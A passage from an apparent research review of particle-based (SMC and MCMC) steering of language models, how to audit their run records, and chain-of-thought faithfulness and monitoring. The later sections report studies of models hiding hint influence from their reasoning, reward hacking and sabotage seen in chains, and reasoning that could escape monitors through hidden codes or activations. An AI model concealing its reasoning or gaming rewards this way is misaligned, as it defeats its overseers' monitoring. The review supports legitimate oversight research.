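Sampling from the power distribution requires looking ahead, for the same reason as conditioning on a constraint. Karan and Du use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the main alternative to SMC for an outer loop. Instead of growing a population, an MCMC program makes repeated random changes to one text, with rules that make its long-run visits match the target. VGB, the method that adds and deletes tokens, is also a random walk of this kind. Karan and Du's program works as follows:

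1. Add a block of tokens to the text, usually at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept or refuse the new version x′ in place of the old version x, with the probability below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then return to step 1 for the next block.

probability of accepting = min( 1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)] )

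Here q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The unknown constant Z cancels. If the base model writes the new ending at normal temperature, the fraction simplifies to (p(x′) / p(x))^(α−1). With α = 4, the program always accepts a new version that is more probable than the old one, and accepts one half as probable with probability 1/8. This rule, called Metropolis-Hastings, guarantees the right distribution in the long run, but the number of rewrites needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

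With 16 blocks and only ten rewrites per block, the model writes over forty times as many tokens as the text contains. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Sample Where You Struggle* that much of this computation is wasted, because the next token is almost certain at most positions. Their approximate version concentrates the rewrites around positions where the model is unsure.

### SMC versions of power sampling

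An SMC program can target the power distribution by generating many texts in parallel. *Power-SMC* (February 2026) does this, using p(s)^α as the intermediate target for each partial text s. In the paper's reported results, the method matched or beat the MCMC version in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and was 7 to 40 times faster.

Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, derive the weights for such a program when it draws tokens at low temperature:

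incremental weight = Σ p(token | s)^α

The sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 1 when the model is certain of the next token and smaller when the model is unsure. In the example above, the weight for the second word is 1 after C and 0.125 after D, which corrects C's share from 16% to 61%. As with masking, the correction comes one word late. In about one in six runs with ten particles, no particle draws C, and the weights can't restore it.

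Markovic-Voronov and colleagues add a reward and a way to look ahead. Their main sampler runs 16 particles and extends each one by a block at low temperature. It multiplies each particle's weight by its reward and resamples when the effective sample size is low. Resampling leaves duplicates, and for each duplicate with a low reward, the sampler proposes a different final block. It continues the old and new versions twice each to see how they are likely to turn out, then chooses between them with a Metropolis-Hastings rule.

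These rewrites don't preserve any fixed target. The growth stage targets the low-temperature distribution times the reward, while the acceptance rule uses the power distribution times the reward. The program also rewrites only low-reward particles, so a particle can move from a low reward to a high one but not back. The method is therefore closer to searching for good answers than to sampling from a known target. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues chose the combination because it was efficient and accurate in practice.

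### Comparing the methods on three models

The table gives results from Markovic-Voronov and colleagues, who took most of the figures for other methods from an earlier paper. Each cell shows the percentage correct on MATH500, then on HumanEval (short Python programs), then on GPQA (multiple-choice science questions). GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used here to train the models on mathematics.

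| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8; 32.9; 27.8 | 49.6; 32.9; 27.8 | 36.2; 41.5; 33.3 |
| Low temperature | 62.8; 52.4; 30.3 | 69.0; 51.2; 35.3 | 36.6; 42.7; 43.0 |
| Best-of-N | 65.0; 60.9; 28.2 | 68.4; 51.2; 34.3 | 42.0; 43.3; 33.8 |
| MCMC power sampling | 70.6; 62.2; 31.8 | 74.8; 57.3; 38.9 | 42.4; 47.0; 34.5 |
| Power-SMC | 71.6; 68.3; 31.3 | 74.2; 58.5; 34.9 | 45.6; 47.5; 32.6 |
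| SMC with reward | 71.0; 78.7; 32.3 | 75.6; 75.0; 38.4 | 51.6; 62.8; 38.8 |
| SMC with reward, lookahead and rewriting | 79.0; 87.8; 38.4 | 78.2; 85.4; 42.4 | 60.4; 78.1; 42.4 |
| GRPO | 74.0; 56.1; 35.4 | 78.5; 53.7; 39.9 | 49.2; 52.4; 33.3 |

Karan and Du claim that power sampling nearly matches reinforcement learning on mathematics and can beat it on other tasks. Results for the two Qwen models on MATH500 and HumanEval support this. However, lowering the temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points that MCMC adds for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. On DeepSeek, which Karan and Du didn't test, power sampling scores well below GRPO on both mathematics and code.

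A later test on a newer model was less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied MCMC power sampling to Qwen3-4B-Base with eight runs per problem. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, accuracy was 10.0%, the same as with ordinary sampling. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling raised accuracy from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always taking the most probable token gave 13.3% with far less computation.

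In the same test, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. These failures may come from the target distribution itself. As α grows, the power distribution concentrates on the most probable text, which Yoshida and colleagues found was usually empty for LLaMA-7B. The effect is milder at α = 4, but a probable text still isn't necessarily a good one.

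Adding a reward gives SMC information that the power samplers lack, especially on HumanEval, where the reward comes from running unit tests and unit tests also determine the final score. The 87.8% therefore measures how well the sampler finds a program when it can test its attempts. It isn't comparable with GRPO's 56.1%, which comes from a model that writes one program without testing it.

SMC with the same reward but no lookahead or rewriting is a fairer baseline. The full method beats it by 3 to 9 points on MATH500 and 9 to 15 on HumanEval, though it also generates extra text for the lookahead. To check whether the extra text alone explains the gain, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues varied the number of particles on 82 HumanEval tasks. Plain SMC with the reward stopped improving at 73%, while the full method reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per task. Best-of-N also stopped at 73%, but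 it ranked programs by their probability under the base model, without using the test results.

The abstract says the method consistently outperforms GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B, and the table confirms this. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO is slightly ahead on MATH500. The paper also calls the method "training-free". The method doesn't train the base model, but its rewards for mathematics and science come from trained process reward models.

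### Particles that are whole hypotheses

A particle can also be a complete explanation of some data. The program compares explanations by how well they predict the data, and a language model suggests new ones or revises old ones. *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) describes an early system that used this loop without particles. A language model wrote statistical models as probabilistic programs, criticised them and tried again. On some tasks, its models were as good as those designed by human experts.

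Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) formulate this kind of search as SMC in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*. In their method, ModelSMC, each particle is a candidate simulator, a program that describes the mechanism producing a scientific system's data. A language model proposes and refines the simulators, and the weights depend on how probable the observed data are under each one. On real scientific systems, ModelSMC found models with interpretable mechanisms and improved posterior predictive checks, which test whether data simulated from the fitted models resemble the real data.

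In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), the particles are hypotheses written in ordinary language. A user doesn't have to decide in advance whether a relationship is linear or periodic, because that can be part of each hypothesis. The method has an SMC version and a Metropolis-Hastings version. It makes predictions by taking a weighted average of the predictions of all the hypotheses. According to the paper, the result is inspectable because a reader can see which hypotheses have high weights and which ones the data have ruled out.

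These weights compare hypotheses by how well they predict the data, whereas the weights in a mathematics run reflect a network's estimate of whether a solution will succeed. Suppose one particle represents the hypothesis that a shop's sales grow by the same amount each month, and another the hypothesis that they grow by the same percentage. If the second hypothesis gives each of ten monthly figures twice the probability that the first does, its particle's weight is 1,024 times as high.

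A high weight only means that a hypothesis scored higher than the others in the population. If sales follow the seasons but no particle mentions seasons, the constant-percentage hypothesis still gets 99.9% of the weight. The seasonal hypothesis gets none because the language model never proposed it, not because the data ruled it out.

### What a language model's proposals do to the guarantees

SMC and MCMC converge on the target distribution only if the program can correct for how it generates proposals. Karan and Du can make this correction because their program has the probability of every token it draws. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* treats the language model as a black box that returns a revised hypothesis without its probability. If the model also reasons before answering, that probability is intractable, as it was for Lew and colleagues' chain-of-thought proposals. A program must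 then estimate the correction or leave it out.

Leaving the two q terms out of the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule lets bias in the language model's proposals affect the result. Suppose the data support two hypotheses equally, but the model proposes switching from the first to the second 90% of the time and from the second to the first 10% of the time. With the full rule, the program spends half its time on each hypothesis. Without the q terms, it accepts every proposed switch and spends 90% of its time on the second.

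In SMC, a missing correction can also cause the data to be counted twice. Suppose two hypotheses are equally plausible beforehand and the data are three times as likely under one of them, so that it should get 75% of the weight. If the language model's prompt includes the data, the model might already propose that hypothesis three times as often. Weighting the proposals by the likelihood would then make the ratio nine to one, giving the hypothesis 90% of the weight. This overconfidence would remain even with unlimited particles.

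Similarly, if three particles state the same hypothesis in different words and the program treats them as separate, equally plausible explanations, that hypothesis gets three times the weight it should.

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and Choi, 2026) gives the language model a narrower role. The language model proposes families of models, such as a type of equation, and a numerical program fits their parameters and calculates how strongly the data support each family. The program then chooses the next experiment to be as informative as possible about which family and parameters are right. On four scientific discovery benchmarks, the method had lower prediction errors than language-model agents and recovered the exact form of the equation more often.

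The numerical program also passes the remaining prediction errors to the language model before its next proposals. These errors can show that a hypothesis is missing, which the weights can't. In the shop example, the constant-percentage hypothesis would have nearly all the weight, but its errors would rise and fall with the seasons.

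## What a particle run records and what it leaves hidden

The log of an SMC run, or run record, can include the program, the partial texts, every weight and each resampling decision. Someone could later go through it to find out why the run returned a particular text. Four tests help to judge how much they could learn:

- Readability: can a person understand the record?
- Completeness: does it contain everything that decided the output?
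- Causation: did the things it contains produce the output, or do they only describe it?
- Prediction: can a person change one entry, rerun the program and predict the effect?

A complete record of how a model produced its output can still be unreadable. Anyone could reproduce the output from a file with the network's weights, its prompt and all its random numbers, but nobody could read that file. An explanation that the model writes after its answer is easy to read, but it can't have caused the answer.

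No published study appears to have tested whether people or models can find faults by reading SMC records. Arguments about the value of these records therefore rest mostly on how the method is designed, with some evidence from the logs of other systems.

### Supervising the process

The hope that explicit steps make AI systems easier to check predates SMC steering. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), from the research organisation Ought, contrasts two ways of building a system. Developers can train the whole system on how good its results are, or they can divide the task into steps that people understand and judge each step by whether it does its own job. For literature review, which Ought was working on at the time, a system built the second way would search for studies, discard those that are irrelevant to the question or have a high risk of bias, and combine the rest.

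Ought gives two main reasons for preferring explicit steps. First, nobody can collect enough outcomes to train a system on forecasts that take decades to check. Second, a system trained on a measure of success may learn to raise it without doing what people wanted. Ought argues that developers can reduce this risk by limiting the amount of computation that nobody can interpret. According to *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky credited the idea mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The idea is now also called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

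Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) expressed multi-step language model systems as probabilistic programs in *Language Model Cascades*. The random variables in a cascade are strings that a language model writes, such as a question, a thought and an answer. A cascade can also condition on a verifier approving every thought, and Puri and colleagues later used this kind of target for particle filtering. Dohan and colleagues considered particle methods somewhat promising but tested nothing beyond rejection sampling.

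A system made of explicit steps can still ignore some of them. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) tries to prevent this by limiting the input to each step. A selection step picks facts from a list, such as "emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice". An inference step receives only these facts, not the question, and writes a new one, such as "emily is afraid of mice". The program adds it to the list, repeats the process and takes the last inference as the answer. The inference step could still use knowledge from its training, but it has no access to the rest of the list.

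When Creswell and colleagues let the model write its selections freely, it often made up facts, so they had it score every listed fact and took the most probable one. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), a follow-up, also restricts selection to the given statements. On ten logic tasks, a seven-billion-parameter model did almost three times as well with this method as alone, and almost twice as well as with a chain of thought. The log shows which facts led to the answer, but its only record of why they were chosen is the network's probabilities. SMC records have the same limitation.

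In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing whether such logs help. They built a viewer called ICE, which records the inputs and outputs of each function call in a language-model program and displays the calls as a tree. One program judged whether a clinical trial had used a placebo by picking one paragraph from the trial's paper and answering from that. It was right for 71% of 48 trials. In all 14 errors, it had failed to pick the part that most clearly mentioned the placebo.

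The researchers rewrote the program to look for evidence in two ways. It listed the groups in the trial and checked whether any had received a placebo, and it also checked each paragraph separately for evidence of a placebo. Accuracy rose to 98%. The traces showed that almost all of the gain came from the paragraph checks, because the group check repeatedly returned "unclear".

Reppert and colleagues could therefore find a fault and a part of their program that contributed almost nothing. But they had written the program themselves and always had the correct answers, so their results are good evidence that logs help developers debug a program, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could spot a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A simple keyword search also reached 94% on this task, so there was little need for the elaborate program.

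### What SMC software saves

The *smc_standard* page of probcomp's documentation includes the code for LLaMPPL's basic SMC loop. The loop saves a record only if the user asks for one. It records all the particles after every step and, after resampling, adds the index of the particle each one was copied from. A reader can use these indices to draw a family tree that includes the texts the run dropped.

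probcomp also provides a web page for viewing the record. To use it, the programmer writes a method that summarises each particle as a string. If a program tracks a budget but the summary contains only the text, a particle can vanish from the tree for no visible reason.

The record is also incomplete in a 2024 copy of the code. The loop doesn't set or save a random seed, so nobody can repeat the draws from the file alone. It records each resampling only when the next step begins, so the file omits any resampling after the last step, and the returned texts can differ from the last recorded population. If the user names a folder but no file, the loop saves the record under the name "None", and the next such run overwrites it. PyPI's *LLaMPPL* page describes the library as a research prototype, and all of these gaps would be simple to fix.

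The weights are also easy to misread. Emara and colleagues reset every weight to 1/N after resampling, while LLaMPPL sets them all to the population's average. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* points out that after either reset, a particle's weight no longer equals the importance weight of its whole text. A high final weight reflects only how well the text did after the last resampling. To see how it did before that, a reader has to trace its ancestors and look up their weights at each earlier step.

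Gen.jl's *Particle Filtering and Sequential Monte Carlo* describes a more general system for probabilistic programs. Its particle filter holds a trace, a weight and a parent index for each particle in the current population. To keep the whole history, a user would have to save these after every step.

Audits of other AI systems have run into missing data too. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) examined logs from agents that look for a particular scientific paper. The logs left out some earlier search results and kept only excerpts of others. They were enough to determine whether an agent had come across the right paper and searched inside it, but not to reconstruct everything the model had read.

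### Testing each part of a run

The table applies the four tests to the parts of an SMC run, assuming that the programmer saves as much as possible.

| Part | Can a person read it? | What a complete record needs | How it affects the output | What a person can predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes, if it is short | Code, prompts, settings, and versions of the model and libraries | Sets the steps and the target | How the target changes |
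| Hand-written potential | Yes, unless it calls another network | Every score, and the version of any outside tool | Blocks tokens or changes weights | Which recorded texts gain or lose weight |
| Proposal | Only the tokens and their probabilities | The prompt at each step and the probability of each token drawn | Determines which texts exist | Little without a rerun |
| Learned twist | Only its values | Every value, and the trained network | Affects which partial texts survive, and sometimes which tokens the program draws | The new odds at the next resampling, for a given new value |
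| Weights | Yes | Every particle's incremental weight at every step | Set the odds in resampling | The new odds, exactly |
| Ancestry | Yes, as a family tree | Each particle's ancestor at every resampling | Determines which texts continue | Little about how a different text would continue |
| Random seed | It has no meaning by itself | The seed and the order of the draws, or the draws themselves | Settles every choice that involves chance | Nothing without a rerun |

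The code for a potential doesn't always explain its scores. For example, Loula and colleagues list another language model's critique of the text so far as a possible potential. The code for it might be three lines long, but the reasons for its scores would be inside the second model. Prompts can also change during a run, as in Grand and colleagues' programs, so a record that contains only the first prompt is incomplete.

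### The case for the record

The main advantage of an SMC record is that it contains the actual weights the program used to select texts. With those weights and the random draws, anyone can recompute which particles were copied. If the result differs from the recorded ancestry, either the program or the record contains an error. An auditor can therefore check the selection without relying on the model's explanation of it.

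The record can also show exactly how much each potential changed a particle's weight. The potentials' scores multiply, so if a weight drops to a tenth, the record can show that a grammar check multiplied it by 1/2 and a style score by 1/5. A potential that gives every particle the same score has no effect on resampling at that step, even if it looks important in the program.

An SMC record also contains each rejected opening and its weight, so a reader can see which alternatives the system generated. The final text alone doesn't show whether there were any.

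An auditor can remove a potential and rerun the program, as Loula and colleagues did across whole benchmarks. To compare two individual runs, the programmer should give each particle its own random numbers at each step. If all particles share one sequence of random numbers, skipping one resampling step shifts every later draw, so the two runs may differ only by chance.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to written reasoning. It hides the passage that a reasoning step cites and has a verifier judge the step again. If the verifier's confidence hardly changes, the passage provided little support for the step. Rerunning an SMC program without a potential instead tests how the potential affected the output.

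### An audit of four particles

Suppose a program continues "The Fed says" with words of at most five letters, the limit that Lew and colleagues used. A classifier also rates how reassuring the finished text is, and a learned twist estimates this rating for partial texts. The program uses four particles, draws tokens with a mask and resamples when the effective sample size falls below 2. After the first step, the record contains these invented values:

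| Opening | Probability kept by the mask | Twist value | Weight | Share of weight | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it will buy bonds | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 82% | 3 |
| the cost of loans | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 8% | 0 |
| rates will rise | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 8% | 1 |
| banks may fail | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2% | 0 |

The effective sample size is 1.5, so the program resamples and sets all the weights to 1. In the second step, the four copies become full sentences. Each new weight is the probability kept by the mask times the classifier's rating, divided by the earlier twist value.

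| Finished text | Probability kept by the mask | Rating | Weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it will buy bonds until May | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 20% |
| it will buy bonds and hold them | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 22.5% |
| it will buy bonds to avert panic | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7.5% |
| rates will rise again in June | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 50% |

The program draws one text in proportion to these weights and returns "it will buy bonds and hold them". An auditor might ask the following questions:

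| Question | Can the record answer it? |
|---|---|
| Why did "banks may fail" disappear? | Yes. With 2% of the weight, it had a 92% chance of getting no copies. |
| Why did "rates will rise" survive when "the cost of loans" didn't? | Yes. They had equal weights, and the random draw favoured one of them. |
| Did the word limit or the twist have more influence on the first selection? | Yes, the twist. Its values differ by a factor of up to 40, and the mask's by a factor of up to 2. |
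| Why didn't the program return the text with the highest weight? | Yes. It draws at random, and that text had a 50% chance. |
| Why did the twist network prefer "it will buy bonds"? | No. The record contains only the value 0.8. |
| Why did the base model propose these openings and none about jobs? | No. The record contains only their probabilities. |
| Would "the cost of loans" have led to a good text? | No. The program dropped it before the classifier could rate it. |

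The record also contains evidence that the twist was wrong. If the twist had scored both surviving openings correctly, their second-step weights would have the same average over many continuations. The three texts about bonds average 0.33, and the one about rates has 1. The twist may have scored the bonds opening about three times too high relative to the rates opening, though four texts are too few to be sure. The auditor can't make this comparison for the two openings that the program dropped. If the twist scored one of them far too low, the auditor can find out only by having the model complete that opening from the record.

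The auditor can work out the effects of some changes without a rerun. If the program hadn't used the twist in the first step, the weights would have been 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, with an effective sample size of 3.7. All four openings would have continued, but the auditor can't tell from the record how "banks may fail" would have ended.

The auditor can also estimate what would happen if the target didn't include the classifier, by dividing each text's final weight by the classifier's rating of that text. The text about rates then has 84% of the weight. This estimate is rough because it depends mostly on one text that survived the first resampling by luck.

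### What the weights leave unexplained

One reason not to rely on the record is that it explains few of the choices behind the text. Resampling 32 particles can at most narrow them to one, a choice worth five bits of information. If each step adds 64 tokens, and the model chooses each token from two equally likely options, then every particle involves 64 bits of choices per step that the record shows but doesn't explain. Many of these choices only affect the wording, but the model could also settle on a plan or a conclusion during a step, before SMC has anything to compare.

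Other tools can help a little to explain why a model proposed something. *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches a model's full training data for passages that match its output word for word, and returns the documents that contain them within seconds. An auditor could use it to see where an odd phrase in a particle occurs in the training data. A match doesn't prove that the model used that document, and the tool works only when the training data can be searched.

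A learned twist makes the record harder to interpret because a single number can determine the result. In the Fed example, the network's values influenced the first selection far more than the word limit did, but a reader of the program would understand only the word limit. If the twist also guides the proposal, the record may contain few rejected texts to examine.

Process supervision shows how a neural network can replace a readable step. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes a process reward model that picked out correct solutions more reliably than a model trained only on final results, although OpenAI didn't know whether the advantage would extend beyond mathematics. In an SMC run, such a model adds another score without any reasons for it.

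Ought warned in 2022 that training for better results could make a system's parts harder to understand. Its example was MuZero, a game-playing program with one network that looks like a model of the game. Because training optimised all the networks together for winning, that network needn't represent the game in a way people can interpret. Similarly, the value network that Feng and colleagues trained from final answers may give a step a high score because it is correct, or because it resembles solutions that were correct for other reasons.

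Complete records are also large. A run with 32 particles of 500 tokens each produces up to 16,000 tokens, or roughly 12,000 words, not counting the weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, saving the probability of every possible next token would add 1.6 billion numbers. The programmer could save only the probabilities of the chosen tokens and recompute the others when needed, as long as the same version of the model is still available.

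Language models could do some of the reading. *SearchAuditor* (2026) uses them to find where long-running search agents went wrong. When GPT-5.5 read a whole log at once, it processed about 69,000 tokens per case on average. SearchAuditor's method combines several kinds of audit without inspecting every step. It used 68% fewer input tokens than checking each step in turn with GPT-5.5, and 78% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8. These logs came from single agents, not particle populations, and a person would still have to decide how far to trust the auditing model.

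A correctly formatted record can also contain mistakes. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025) compared two models that had to write their reasoning in a fixed format. On one task, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, structured its solutions correctly but made mistakes in individual steps, which an auditor who checked only the structure would have missed.

When a language model writes the SMC program, as in Grand and colleagues' DisCIPL, someone has to compare the program with what the user asked for. The weights can't reveal an error in the target, as the faulty 102-character program showed. If the planner gets the request wrong, the `check` method it writes may contain the same mistake. This review takes less reading than a full run record and covers every run of the same program, but DisCIPL writes a new program for each request.

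## Compared with chain-of-thought reasoning

SMC uses extra computation to write several texts at once and compare them in ordinary code. Most current language models use extra computation to write one longer text, in which the model writes intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and continues from them to the answer. A chain of thought is easier to follow than a table of weights and ancestors, but it comes from the same network whose choices a reader wants to understand.

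### From prompts to training

Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting technique. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) traces it to Wei and colleagues, who found that models solved complex problems much better when the prompt included examples with worked steps. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" also helped.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), to write long chains of thought. The model writes a chain and an answer, the training program scores the answer, and an update makes chains that led to high scores more likely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the reward normally depends only on the result, so training shapes the chain only through its contribution to a good answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), models trained this way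 now dominate benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

A chat model that follows a "step by step" prompt has to keep its steps as polite and harmless as the rest of its output. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning instead makes the chain of thought a private workspace, where the model can write anything without a penalty. This reduces the pressure on the model to hide things when it writes the chain, but the training also doesn't reward the model for describing the network's computation accurately.

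### Who can read the chain

Chains of thought do best on readability out of the four tests for a record (readability, completeness, causation and prediction). Models learn from human writing and mostly keep to ordinary language, but training that rewards only results does little to keep their reasoning readable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites evidence that leading models sometimes depart from standard English and use words unnaturally. OpenAI added plain-language interpretations when it published excerpts from the chains of thought of agents that had misbehaved. Davies and Bearman suggest that developers report an average legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), as Google DeepMind already does.

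Many users can't see the full chain. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern running models, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries, by design. Accounts of Anthropic's models differ. *Beyond Training* describes a setting that returns the raw chain, while *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) lists the Claude 4 models among those that share only summaries. Developers have reasons to withhold chains, because competitors could train on them and they sometimes contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out. But a summary may omit a sentence that an auditor needs. Someone who runs an open model can save its full chain as easily as an SMC log.

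### Hints that the chain doesn't mention

A chain of thought is a complete record if it contains everything that determined the answer. Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the answer switches to C, they check whether the chain mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before reasoning models existed. According to Young, they attributed answers to authority figures or gave the models worked examples whose answers followed a pattern, such as always being in the same position. These cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but their chains of thought never mentioned the cues.

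In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space alone doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning that made a model rely on hints more often to earn rewards, and the chains mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

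Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The rate at which the chain acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and was 35.5% for one of the six.

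These percentages depend on who or what judges the chains. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between studies mean little. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer misses much of the evidence. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and have less room for such details.

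The omissions may also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one way to find it, which is to ask pairs of questions that can't both be answered yes. If a model answers yes both to "Is A larger than B?" and to "Is B larger than A?", with a plausible argument each time, at least one argument is unlikely to be the real reason for the answer. The paper finds that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones, but their chains still don't always match how they reached their answers.

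### Whether the chain causes the answer

The network reads its chain while producing the answer, so a chain, unlike a later explanation, can be a cause. Davies and Bearman list three ways in which it can still mislead a reader:

- The network has already settled on an answer, and the chain only justifies it. Planted hints can reveal this.
- The network needs the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can test for this by changing or removing parts of the chain.
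- The chain carries a hidden code in its choice of words. If so, rewording it without changing its meaning should lower the model's accuracy.

Hint tests therefore cover only part of the problem. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have drawn overly strong conclusions from them. A network's computation is spread over many activations, so any account of it in ordinary language leaves things out. A chain that omits a hint may be incomplete but still describe real steps in the computation.

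Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models with three to eight billion parameters. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful in every setting. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one, about 60% of the time. Where the answer changed, the chain had affected it, even though it didn't mention the hint. In a further analysis, they found that such chains can carry part of the hint's influence, for example by steering the argument towards the hinted option.

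Zaman and Srivastava also sampled up to 128 chains per question, to see whether a hint missing from one chain would appear in another. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the smaller Gemma model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 chains. The two Llama models stayed below 50%. Hints in the formatting or in a data field hardly ever appeared, however many chains the models wrote.

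The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because even if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time. An auditor usually needs to know about the one chain that led to a decision, and that chain would still omit the hint 87% of the time. Brevity also seems a poor explanation for the omissions, since Chen and colleagues found that the chains that omitted the hint were longer. Still, Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting the hint doesn't make the rest of the chain false.

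For the prediction test, an auditor can edit one step in a chain of thought and have the model continue from there. Lanham and colleagues made such changes in 2023 by cutting Claude models' chains short, adding mistakes or rewording them. Young reports that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks, so an auditor can run this experiment but can't reliably predict the result. With an SMC record, the auditor can at least calculate how changing a weight would alter the next resampling.

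### Reasoning that has to be written down

The case for reading a model's chain of thought rests partly on a limit of the transformer. Within one pass, information moves only upwards through the layers, and a late result can return to the first layer only as a written token. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can handle therefore has to write out intermediate results. If a network has 80 layers and each can do one step, a calculation of 500 dependent steps has to pass through the written text several times.

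Korbak and colleagues conclude that for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can normally understand what it writes there. They distinguish this need from a mere tendency to write reasoning down, which a model could lose without becoming less capable. Even when a model needs the chain, it could still do the incriminating part of the reasoning in its activations, so the chain may not contain everything relevant. A model also doesn't need the chain for harmful actions that take little thought.

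This helps to explain why chains do badly on hint tests. Choosing the option that a professor recommends takes almost no reasoning, even if the question is hard. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites similar evidence from a benchmark called MonitorBench, where influences were harder to detect in the chain when they mainly affected the final answer than when they shaped the steps leading to it.

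A chain can be useful for safety even if it is incomplete. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the chain and flags signs of misconduct. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so, and one that wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI already uses such monitors to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

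Guan and colleagues used 13 evaluations of three types to measure how well monitors work. In the first type, the researchers change something in the prompt, as in the hint tests, and the monitor has to detect its influence. The second type uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways. In one, the model has to calculate the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, from its lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts identified three sets of physical principles that could lead to the answer, and the monitor has to find one of them in the chain of thought. The third type uses behaviour that the researchers can verify independently. For example, a model whose code passes the tests for an impossible programming task must have cheated.

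The score is the share of real cases that the monitor detects, multiplied by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that is right about 90% of the cases in each group scores 0.81.

Hints complicate the scoring because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options when it has no hint, and when it has one, follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. It then picks the hinted option 85% of the time, compared with 25% without the hint. From this 60-point difference, we can infer that the hint caused at least 60/85, or 71%, of these choices. A monitor that flags 71% of them therefore gets a perfect detection score, although the hint caused 80/85, or 94%.

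Across the evaluations, monitors given only the chain did much better than monitors given only the model's actions and answers. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' finding about long chains that omit hints, because Guan and colleagues compared the same models at different levels of reasoning effort. They also found that a small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation overall.

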